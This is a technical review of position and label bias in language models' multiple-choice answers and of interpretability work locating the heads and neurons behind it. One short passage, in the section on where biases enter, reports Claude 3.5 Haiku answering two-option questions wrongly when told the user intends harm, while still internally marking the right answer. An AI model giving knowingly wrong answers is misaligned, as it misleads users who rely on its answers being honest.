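A small position bias shows up in a model's choices only within a narrow range of difficulty. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that when models chose between two economic options, position mattered mainly if the options were close in utility. A test on which a model gets nearly every question right is therefore weak evidence that it has no bias. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 98.7 per cent of 77 law-school admission questions correctly in the original order and 97.4 per cent after shuffling.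 Few of those questions can have been close enough for position to matter. On a larger set, small models changed 25 to 30 per cent of their answers, gaining about as many correct answers as they lost, and the paper attributes these changes to randomness. But a strongly biased model would also gain about as many as it lost if the right answers were spread evenly over the positions both before and after shuffling.

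*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) varied the uncertainty by giving five models Italian questions with one right and one plausible wrong answer, first with a passage that contained the answer and then without it. With the passage, Gemini 1.5 was right 93.0 per cent of the time when the right answer came first and 90.9 per cent when it came second. Without it, the figures were 76.5 and 61.2 per cent. Removing the passage widened the gap for most of the models, though Gemini 2 and Phi-4 then did better when the right answer came second than when it came first. The answers were always labelled A and B in that order, so these gaps measure selection bias.

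The type of content can also affect which position a model favours. Labruna and colleagues showed the models pairs of replies from an online debating forum, one of which had changed the original poster's mind, and asked which was more persuasive. All five models favoured the second reply. Gemma 3 12B picked the persuasive reply 82.3 per cent of the time when it came second and 30.2 per cent when it came first. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that stronger arguments tend to follow weaker ones, but they did not test this.

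A fixed $p$ is a simplification. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. She varied the order and the other features of the prompt independently. The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the prompt, but the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in log-odds depending on the wording. Moving a document from second to first place multiplied its odds by 1.4 at the low end and 5.9 at the high end. The test used only 13 pairs of words, and choosing between conflicting documents is not the same as choosing between lettered options. Even so, an estimate of $p$ from one template may not hold for another.

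### Long lists and attention maps

Long lists create uncertainty too. The September 2026 study *Overwhelmed by Choice* mostly used lists of 5 to 160 candidates, with up to 640 in one test. It measured how far the model's score for the right answer exceeded its score for the best wrong one. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, Llama-3.1-8B's length-adjusted margin fell from 0.57 with 5 candidates to −0.10 with 160. Accuracy on a larger sample of such questions fell from 95.3 to 62.2 per cent. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text did not reduce accuracy on this task, so prompt length was not the main problem.

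Models chose options near the top more often as the lists grew longer. With 160 possible answers to medical diagnosis questions, three models made between 46 and 81 per cent of their choices from the first fifth of the list, compared with the 20 per cent expected from an even spread. The preference remained when the researchers reversed the index numbers, so it was not a preference for low numbers. Part of the increase may have the same cause as in the table above, which is that a constant advantage for early candidates decides more of the choices as the gap between candidates shrinks.

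The study also proposes that once a model favours an early option, later options are less likely to replace it. The researchers left the right answer out, noted which wrong answer scored highest, and then inserted the right answer at different places. The later it appeared, the more often the model still chose that wrong answer. This fits their explanation, but a penalty that grew with an option's distance from the top would produce the same result.

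With 80 candidates, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini both chose early ones, even though Llama spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi attended more to late candidates. This suggests that inferring the bias from attention maps would have missed it in Llama and got its direction wrong in Phi.

This mismatch can happen because attention weights show which tokens a head attends to but not what information it copies from them, and that information may raise or lower a candidate's score. An average over many heads can also hide the few that affect the answer, and information about an early candidate can reach the final position through tokens in between. Attention could therefore still cause the bias. An attention map can suggest which heads to examine, but only an intervention can show whether they affect the answer.

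### Model size and reasoning

Larger models tend to have smaller biases, but there are many exceptions. The table gives more results from the October 2026 study by Li and colleagues. It shows the gap, in percentage points, between a model's best and worst accuracy as the right answer moves. This gap combines position and label bias.

| Model | Direct answer, English | Direct answer after five examples, English | Step by step, English | Step by step, Chinese | Step by step, Arabic |
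|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when both answered directly in English. GPT-5.2 was among the steadiest models in English but had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning. Worked examples made the smallest model's bias much worse, possibly because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly distributed.

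Competence may matter more than size. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models that pick the best of several answers to questions about videos. Across ten configurations, less accurate models favoured option A more (rank correlation −0.95). However, that trend depended on one weak model, Phi-3.5-Vision, and the paper found no relation between accuracy and bias among the capable models. It describes a threshold of competence below which a model falls back on early options, but only one model fell below it, which is weak evidence for where the threshold lies.

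Current large models are still sensitive to order. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten of them to rate the sentiment of film reviews from 1 to 5, then reversed the meaning of the scale. The share of ratings that changed in meaning ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 19.5 per cent for the most affected model. With random sampling switched on, six of the ten models changed significantly more ratings after the reversal than when the same prompt was repeated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 10.5 per cent after the reversal and none on repetition, whereas Grok 4.3 changed 9.5 per cent after the reversal and 7.5 per cent on repetition. Some of the changes may have occurred because a scale on which 5 means "very negative" is unusual.

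Reasoning before answering usually reduces position bias on exam questions. After testing DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, Li and colleagues called models with extended reasoning "almost immune" to it. In the log-odds account, this may be because $c$ is large when a model has worked out the answer before writing the letter, so $p$ has little effect.

By the same argument, reasoning should help less when it leaves the options nearly tied. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on long lists without much reducing the preference for early candidates. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied models that rate texts by choosing from a list of scores. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rated stories, a statistic measuring its position bias fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort.

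### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better, and the choice is frequently close. These judges differ greatly in how strongly they favour one position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer departed from one half. The departure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers had predicted values below 0.05 for three reasoning models, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.038, was below that threshold.

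Order can affect a model's answers even when its average position preference is near zero, because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini mostly chose the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is close to an even split, yet order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that choose between images. A judge with 4 billion parameters chose the first image 48.2 per cent of the time, where an even spread would give 27.8 per cent. A version with 8 billion parameters was close to even, at 27.3 per cent, but its choice still depended on the order for 43.0 per cent of the prompts.

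The favoured position can vary between tasks within a single model. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had the JEV model compare pairs of political statements. The model leaned towards the second statement in one replication and showed almost no lean in another, although swapping the order changed a similar share of answers in each (8.8 and 8.5 per cent). Judges as a group seem to favour the first option more often. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges favoured the first answer on average for every criterion and language tested. When comparing overall quality, they chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 16.4 per cent of comparisons, and whichever came second in 5.4 per cent.

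*Who Judges Matters* (2026) distinguishes strong position bias from random inconsistency by how often a judge's verdict changes when two answers swap places. If the judge ignores position and picks its preferred answer with probability $r$ each time, its two verdicts will differ with probability $2r(1-r)$, which is at most one half. If it ignores content and picks the first answer with probability $q$, they will differ with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is at least one half. Verdicts that differ well over 50 per cent of the time are therefore a sign of position bias. By this calculation, a Gemma judge picked the first answer because of its position in about 88 per cent of its choices. Verdicts from Llama and Qwen judges differed less than half the time, which could reflect either noise or a milder bias.

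*OSCAR* (2026) puts a figure on how much averaging over both orders hides such a judge's preferences. For nearly equal answers, the judge's response to a difference in quality shrinks by a factor of about

$$1 - D^2$$

where $D$ is the difference between the rates at which it picks the first and the second of two equal answers. For a judge that picks the first 88 per cent of the time, $D$ is 0.76 and the factor is 0.42, so the averaged verdicts reflect less than half of its original sensitivity. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, avoid this by estimating content and position as separate terms, as in the worked example. Their method also works when judges may declare a tie, because the tie option cancels out of the log-odds between the two answers.

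Position can matter even when a judge has a good reason for its choice. *Tampered ML* (October 2026) asked models to choose between a research proposal and a copy with a planted flaw. The models often picked the original in one order but not the other. Claude Opus 4.7 checked the reasons they gave when they chose correctly in only one order, and found that the more capable models had identified the flaw in over 86 per cent of cases. Most of these correct choices were therefore not lucky guesses from always choosing the same position. The check covered only the order in which each model chose correctly, so it doesn't show whether the models missed the flaw in the other order or noticed it and gave it too little weight.

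## How a model gets from the option texts to an answer letter

In the tea-and-coffee prompt, the model has to choose a drink and then output the letter beside it. The layout complicates the second step because each letter comes before its text, and the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the vector at "A" can't contain anything about tea. The earliest positions where the model can combine the letter and the drink are the token "tea" and the line break after it.

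### Correct-letter heads

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied this computation in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. Smaller versions could not do the task. On MMLU, the 70-billion version gave the right letter 68 per cent of the time, and the 7-billion version 26 per cent, barely above chance. When the researchers scored the option texts instead of the letters, the 7-billion version reached 32 per cent, so it had some knowledge that it could not turn into letters. It also failed when the question quoted a word and asked which option matched it, although it still answered with one of the four letters.

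The researchers calculated how much each head and MLP in the large model added directly to the logit of the right letter, relative to the average for the four letters. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 per cent of the positive contributions. Copying all 45 outputs from one prompt into another with a different right answer usually made the model give the first prompt's letter.

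Lieberum and colleagues looked most closely at the *correct-letter heads*, which attend from the final token to the right option's label and raise that letter's logit. The vector at a label cannot contain the text that follows it, so these heads need other information to find the right label. Using path patching, the researchers traced much of this information to earlier heads, called *content gatherers*, which attend from the final token to the last tokens of the right option's text. One of them, head 18 in layer 24, had little direct effect on the letter logits but strongly affected where the correct-letter heads attended.

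In the correct-letter heads, a three-dimensional part of the *queries* (the vectors computed from the current token) and the *keys* (the vectors they are compared with) was enough to preserve performance. The keys of the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and when the right answer was C, the query pointed towards the C corner. That corner could stand for the letter C or the third item in a list.

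To test whether the heads use an option's place in the list or its letter, the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P. The three-dimensional version then recovered between a third and a half of the performance, measured by the log-probability of the right letter. The heads therefore seem to use both an option's place in the list and something specific to the usual letters. Place in the list means first, second or third rather than a token's distance from the start of the prompt, since the researchers copied between prompts of different lengths. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads contributed almost nothing.

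Not all of the 45 components were this flexible. Some heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option was right, and most of the MLPs helped one or two letters much more than the others. These parts may balance each other on average, but any imbalance would produce a label bias. When the right answer was B, copying in almost any one of the 45 components lowered the logit of B, which Lieberum and colleagues could not explain.

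### Selecting an answer and promoting its letter

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues looked for the same steps in three smaller open models. They used MMLU, HellaSwag (a sentence-completion benchmark), and a task that requires no knowledge, with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" In each test, they saved the vector at the final token from a prompt with the right answer at B and inserted it at the same layer in a prompt with the right answer at A.

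In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the inserted vector decisively changed the output to B only from layer 24 onwards. A single attention head in that layer caused most of the change. The logit lens showed the letter emerging later, with the largest increases at layers 26 and 29. The final token therefore holds the information that determines the answer before it represents that answer as a letter.

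In each of Olmo's later layers, only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affected the score of any answer letter. The MLPs raised the scores of all four letters by similar amounts, which makes the model more likely to answer with a letter but does not affect which one. Olmo differs in this respect from Chinchilla, and also from GPT-2, in which a few neurons favour "A" (the subject of the next section).

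Two of the patching tests suggest that Olmo's layers have different roles. Layer 24 was decisive when the two prompts differed in the position of the right answer, and layer 29 was decisive when the position stayed the same but the labels changed from letters to digits. One possible explanation, according to Wiegreffe and colleagues, is that layer 24 supplies the position of the answer and layer 29 supplies the label at that position.

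Unusual labels made the second step easier to see. With options marked Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, then switched abruptly to the listed letters, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. This could happen if a model has learned to associate the second option with "B" and must override that association when the label is Z. When the labels were the digits 1 to 4, the probabilities of A to D stayed negligible.

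### The winner's position comes before its letter

Both studies intervened mainly at the final token, so they could have missed a choice made earlier in the prompt. Wong and colleagues therefore examined the tokens in between, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, and 100 questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?"

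They first trained a linear probe on the vector at the line break after each option, to predict whether the model would choose that option. The probe did poorly in early layers and well from the middle layers on. Without retraining, it also ranked the right option first on every colour question across layers 12 to 27 in Llama and 20 to 35 in Qwen3. This suggests that the models compute something like a correctness score for each option as they read it.

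A second probe used only tokens after the whole list to predict which of the four options was the winner. It worked in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in later layers at the tokens of "Answer: (". In an ordinary prompt, however, the second option is always B, so the predictions could have been based on either the winner's position or its letter.

To separate position from letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, left the texts in place and applied the same probe without retraining. If tea is still first but is now labelled C, a probe that reads positions will give "first" and one that reads letters will give "C". At the last line break, the probe's answers matched the chosen option's position in the middle layers but did not match its new letter in any layer. Near the final bracket the result reversed, and in late layers the probe identified the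 new letter almost perfectly. The models evidently represent which option they have chosen before they represent the letter to output.

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers also patched these vectors. In one set of tests, they changed the prompt by swapping only the letters of the right option and another option. In the other, they swapped only the texts. They then copied vectors at the line breaks from the original prompt to the changed one, matching options either by text or by letter. They copied either the whole vector or only its component along the probe's direction, which is the correctness score. The table shows how far this restored the logit of the original answer letter, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration.

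| Change to the prompt | Options matched by | Llama, score only | Llama, whole vector | Qwen3, score only | Qwen3, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped | text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters swapped | letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Texts swapped | text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Texts swapped | letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Suppose tea is the right answer, lettered A in the original prompt and B in the changed one. Matching by letter gives tea's high score to coffee, now lettered A, and coffee's low score to tea. This restored most of the logit of "A" in Llama and a little under half of it in Qwen3. The scores at the line breaks therefore affect the answer.

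Wong and colleagues infer from the contrast between the rows that the score is tied more to an option's letter than to its text. But patching between options matched by text would have little effect even if the score marked only correctness, because tea is right in both prompts and the patch replaces one high score with another. The whole-vector results are better evidence of a link with the letter. Swapping the letters left tea's position and text unchanged, yet copying the vector from the line break after "(A) tea" to the one after "(B) tea" fully restored the logit of "A" in Llama. The vector at that line break must therefore contain information about the letter as well as the score.

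By contrast, copying the part of the vector from which the second probe reads the winner's position did almost nothing at the last line break or at the word "Answer". It had a strong effect only at the final bracket. The model may not use the early record of the winner, or it may hold the same information in several places, such as the line breaks of the individual options, so that changing one copy makes little difference. There is therefore good evidence that a probe can read the early choice, but not yet that this choice causes the answer.

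### Why the first option looks different

Wong and colleagues also compared the vectors at the labels, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The vectors clustered by position, and the main direction of variation separated the first label from the others.

They suggest two reasons, both of which follow from the model reading the list in order. At the first label, the model has no earlier item to compare with, so it may not yet represent an item's number. Later labels can also carry a trace of earlier options. At "C", for example, the vectors differed according to whether B had been the right answer. "A" can't carry such a trace because no option precedes it.

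These differences would arise even in an unbiased model, but they mean that the first option can be distinctive without any preference for the letter A. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the first option still differed from the others in both models.

The shuffled labels affected the other clusters differently in the two models. In Llama, the clusters' arrangement still mostly followed list order. In Qwen3 it changed substantially, which suggests that the model's representation of "second" depends partly on the label being B. Training on ordinary text probably does little to teach a model to separate position from label, since lettered lists nearly always run in alphabetical order. That doesn't explain why Llama separates them better, and Wong and colleagues do not identify a cause. The two models differ in size, training data and training method.

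In a model like Qwen3, putting (B) above (A) may also disturb the model's representation of position, so the position and label effects measured in the worked example could interact.

### An index into the list

The findings so far suggest that the model does something like looking up an item by its index in a program. It works out that the answer is, say, number 2, and then fetches the label of item 2. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this account directly in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of studying models' internal workings.

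Their test uses pairs of prompts. Suppose the first has the labels A, B, C and D and the right answer is fourth, so the model outputs "D". The second has the labels Q, Z, R and X and the right answer is second, so the model outputs "Z". If we copy only the index from the second prompt into the first, the model should output "B", the second label in the first prompt. If we copy the answer letter instead, it should output "Z". The researchers trained a method to find one part of the residual stream that behaves like the index and another that behaves like the letter. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted output.

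| Task and model | Index, average over layers | Index, best layer | Letter, average over layers | Letter, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Colours, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 78% | 100% | 86% | 95% |
| ARC-Easy, Gemma 2 2B | 76% | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| ARC-Easy, Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 84% | 88% | 99% |

In Gemma, the index appeared in the middle layers, first at the label of the right option and then at the final token. These results are the strongest causal evidence for an index, though the averages overstate its strength somewhat because they include pairs that differ only in the position of the right answer. For those pairs, copying the index and copying the letter should give the same output. Mueller and colleagues also discarded every pair in which the model got either question wrong, so their results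 describe how models reach right answers. A biased wrong answer could arise in some other way.

An index may also become less precise in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" with up to 20 clauses. When they copied internal vectors between prompts, position alone determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the others came from clauses near the one the position indicated. The models compensated with two other mechanisms. One looks up a name through the word paired with it, and the other points directly to the name. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the models' output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for an exact position alone.

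This was not a multiple-choice test, but an imprecise index could create a position bias without any preference for a position. Suppose a test has four options, with the right answers spread evenly across them, and an index of 2 or 3 leads the model to each neighbouring option 10 per cent of the time, while an index of 1 or 4 is always accurate. The model would then choose the first and last options 27.5 per cent of the time each, and the two middle ones 22.5 per cent each. This may not happen with short lists, since earlier studies found that position alone worked well with two or three items.

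### When the question comes after the options

If the prompt gives the options before the question, a model has no basis for scoring each option's correctness as it reads the list. The causal mask keeps information about the question out of the vectors at the options. For example, the vector at the line break after "tea" is the same whether the question asks for the better drink on a cold morning or the drink with more caffeine.

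A similar difficulty can arise even when the question comes first. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors and the first option is "rock", whether that option is correct depends on the second, which the model has not yet processed.

Some Llama 3 models nevertheless answer options-first prompts well on some tasks. The heads that add most to the right letter are also nearly the same as in question-first prompts. A correctness score stored at each option therefore cannot be the only mechanism, and it may not be the main one. However, these heads act at the end of the computation, and different earlier steps could feed into them. The models could use stored scores when the question comes first and compare the options later when it does not.

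The objection does not rule out an index, because the model could compute one at the final token, which can draw on both the options and the question in either layout. It does limit what Wong and colleagues' results can show, because all their prompts put the question first. In an options-first prompt, the line break after the last option comes before the question, so the model cannot have made a choice based on the question at that point.

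### Reading the answer from one head

If certain heads select the answer, it should be possible to read the answer from them and ignore the model's output. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, did this with what they call *select-and-copy heads*. For each option $i$, they calculated

$$S_i = q_N \cdot k_{t_i}$$

where $q_N$ is the head's query at the final token and $k_{t_i}$ is its key at the line break after the option. They took the option with the highest score as the head's answer. The calculation leaves out the rotation that normally encodes the distance between two tokens, so an option's distance from the end of the prompt does not affect the comparison directly. Information about position can still be present in the query and keys themselves.

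The researchers used 5 per cent of each dataset to pick the best head and tested it on the rest. They then shuffled the option texts while keeping the letters in place, repeated the procedure, and counted the questions answered correctly both times. The table gives the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Model, original order | Best head, original order | Model, right both times | Best head, right both times |
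|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1% | 62.5% | 48.6% | 50.7% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 80.7% | 84.2% | 73.1% | 78.6% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 39.2% | 64.0% | 22.5% | 54.3% |
| HaluDialogue (dialogue) | 51.5% | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.1% |

The largest gap appeared in the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 18.9 per cent on HaluDialogue while its best head scored 68.7 per cent. The model evidently had much of the information it needed but lost it between selection and output. Selection bias may not explain the whole loss, because every question offered "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never right, and a model could lose points by choosing them. The best head did not always outscore the full model. On MMLU, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 75.3 per cent and its best head scored 74.5 per cent.

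Llama 3.1 8B depends on its select-and-copy heads, since setting all their outputs to zero reduced its accuracy almost to chance. Most of the consistently accurate ones were in layers 12 to 21 of 32, and four of them were more accurate than the model's own output on all four tests. They also worked with different label symbols. They attend to the line break after an option, unlike the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that the line break in Llama carries information about the letter. A select-and-copy head could copy that information to the final token.

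Reading a head directly did not always make answers more stable. On HellaSwag, 85 per cent of the head's right answers stayed right after the shuffle, compared with 57 per cent of the model's. On MMLU, the figures were 81 per cent for the head and 82 per cent for the model, so the head was more accurate but no more stable. The comparison is rough, because the best head before the shuffle could be a different one from the best head after it. Tulchinskii and colleagues also note that the heads sometimes favour certain options, partly matching the whole model's bias. Some of the bias therefore seems to be present by the time these heads select an answer, but because the letters were fixed, it is unclear whether the bias is towards positions or labels.

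### Where the two biases could enter

These results suggest the hypothesis that position bias enters when the model selects an option, and label bias enters when it binds that option to a letter or outputs the letter. None of the studies above tested this. Wong and colleagues state that they did not evaluate position bias.

Some indirect evidence supports the first half. The scores at the line breaks affect the answer, so a model that adds a little to the first option's score would favour that option under any label. A signal unrelated to correctness can also redirect the selecting heads. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. The model's internal marker of the correct answer was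 still stronger on the right option in 93 per cent of cases, but the heads that normally attend to the right option often attended to the wrong one. Suppressing a single feature associated with refusal restored accuracy to 93 per cent. A position signal could interfere in the same way, though a fixed one would not explain the switch from primacy to recency in the colour and CV tests.

Label bias could enter at several of the later steps. Chinchilla has heads that attend to one letter regardless of the question. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the logit lens showed an early preference for A, at layer 20 of 28, which Wiegreffe and colleagues think may reflect how common the token is in training text. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) examined Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. It identified four heads that concentrate on a single option label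 under every set of labels tested, though how strongly they do so varies with the set. A later section covers heads that researchers have linked to the biases themselves.

The four prompts of the worked example vary position and label independently, so reading the index while the model answers them could test the hypothesis. The options should be nearly tied, because a small bias rarely changes an easy answer. If the hypothesis is right, the index in the middle layers will already favour one position, by the same amount whichever letters label the options, and the label effect will appear only in later layers.

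Interventions could then test each half separately. Removing the part of the line-break scores that depends only on position should bring the position effect $p$ to zero and leave the label effect $l$ and the content effect $c$ unchanged. To test labels, one could copy the same index into prompts that differ only in their letters. If a letter still received a higher logit than the others at the same position, the difference would come from binding or output.

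Moving the question after the options would test whether position bias depends on the model scoring the options as it reads them. The model could not score any option until it had seen the whole list, so the bias should change if it depends on that scoring. The hypothesis would fail for any model in which relabelling the options changes the index itself. Qwen3 is the obvious model to test for this, because its representation of position already depends on the letters.

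## Tracing a bias to components: GPT-2's preference for "A"

Researchers look for the heads and neurons that make a model output "A" too often by comparing its runs on matched prompts, screening every component with a quick calculation, and then intervening on the few that stand out. Li and Gao linked such a preference in GPT-2, a family of four models that OpenAI released in 2019, to particular neurons and heads. They reported repairs that raised accuracy from zero to nearly 100 per cent. The links are plausible, but the repairs almost certainly relied on being given the right answers.

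### Matched prompts and a score

The two prompts in a pair should differ only in their labels or only in the order of the options, as neighbouring prompts do in the four-prompt design. They should also have the same number of tokens, so that every vector in one run has a counterpart in the other.

The usual score is the *logit difference*, $D = \text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(B)$. Accuracy is a poor substitute because it doesn't change until $D$ crosses zero. The logit difference also lets us split each component's contribution into bias and content, as the worked example did for the whole model. Let $D_1$ be what a component adds to $D$ when option X is lettered A, and $D_2$ what it adds when Y is lettered A. Then

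$$\text{selection bias} = \frac{D_1 + D_2}{2} \qquad \text{content} = \frac{D_1 - D_2}{2}$$

A neuron that adds 0.9 in the first case and 0.7 in the second contributes 0.8 to the bias and 0.1 to the preference for X. Running both prompts again with (B) above (A) separates letter bias from position bias. The neuron's contribution to the bias stays at 0.8 if it favours the letter A, and becomes −0.8 if it favours the first option, which is now lettered B.

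### Screening with direct contributions

A token's logit is the product of the final vector and a fixed *output vector* for that token, written $W_U[A]$ for "A". A component with output $z$ at the last token therefore adds directly to the logit difference the amount

$$\frac{(W_U[A] - W_U[B]) \cdot z}{s}$$

where $s$ is the scale by which the model divides the final vector. This calculation, *direct logit attribution*, applies the logit lens to one component and needs only one run of the model. It misses components that act through others, such as Chinchilla's content gatherers.

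Li and Gao used a slightly different formula, $W_U\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the model's final normalisation. As written, this formula rescales each component's output separately. A head with a tiny output then gets the same score as a head with a large one in the same direction, and the scores no longer add up to the model's logit difference. For neurons, Li and Gao partly avoided the problem by first picking the ten with the largest outputs.

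### Screening with gradients

Activation patching includes indirect effects. If $a$ is a component's output in one run, $a'$ its output in the other and $M$ the score, the effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

This takes a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, which computes the slope of the score with respect to each output:

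$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from $a$ to $a'$. Suppose the patched component controls how a later head divides its attention between two tokens, and the patch moves the log-odds of the first token from 4 to −4. The later head's attention weight on that token falls from 0.98 to 0.02, but the slope at the starting point is only about 0.018, so the estimated fall is 0.14.

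In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error comes from how later layers react, as in this example, and little from the patched component itself. They compared the estimates with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread between the largest and smallest true effects. In one GPT-2 task, the estimate for head 11 in layer 4 was 4.4 times too small, which moved the head from 7th place to 27th.

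Zhang and Wang also give a score for spotting unreliable estimates:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

Here $\delta = a' - a$, and $H$ measures how the slope changes. A score near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The underestimated GPT-2 head scored 1.32. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, flagging components that scored above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of those with errors above 50 per cent, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large.

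Adding the missing term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, reduced the average error on the GPT-2 task from 18.1 to 12.0 per cent, and splitting the correction into five steps reduced it to 3.0 per cent. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Averaging over more prompts does not necessarily make attribution patching more accurate, because its estimates for the same components tend to be wrong in the same direction each time. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found this in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, where four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in a GPT-2 example. Consistent errors are also easier to correct. On a factual completion task, corrections learned from a few exact measurements reduced the error in the average effects by 75 to 79 per cent.

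Like activation patching, attribution patching cannot detect a push towards "A" that is the same in both prompts, because both formulas give zero when $a' = a$.

### Removing a component

Ablation can reveal whether a component adds the same push towards "A" on every question, but the result depends on what replaces the component's output. Setting the output to zero can give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the bias. An average over many prompts is closer to what those layers usually receive, but if all the prompts are multiple-choice questions, the average includes the push towards "A" and the ablation leaves the bias in place. An average over ordinary text would be a better replacement.

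*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) keeps an attention head but makes it attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones. With tokens numbered from 0, the attention weight from token $i$ to each of them is $1/(i+1)$. This removes the head's response to both position and content, so the method cannot show which mattered.

Other components may also compensate for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. If we remove a neuron that favours "A", this head may suppress "A" less, and the neuron will look less important than it is. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) shows compensation increasing in Pythia-410M as researchers removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copied tokens almost stopped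 suppressing them.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) search for such backups by measuring how much more a component matters after the main ones are removed. In all eight models they tested outside the GPT-2 family, these backups outperformed matched sets of random components. Components can also matter only as a group. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers disabled sets of heads to make a model produce a chosen kind of error. For 50 sets of two or more heads, disabling just one head from the set never produced the target result.

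A positive result also needs a control, because almost any damage to a model can make it less certain and shrink its logit difference. Removing a suspected head should reduce the bias more than removing randomly chosen heads that are in the same layers and have outputs of similar size.

### Adjusting all the heads together

Because heads interact, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all of them at once. They multiply the output of each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ by a gate $G_{\ell,h}$ between 0 and 1, leave the model's own weights unchanged, and tune the gates to minimise

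$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

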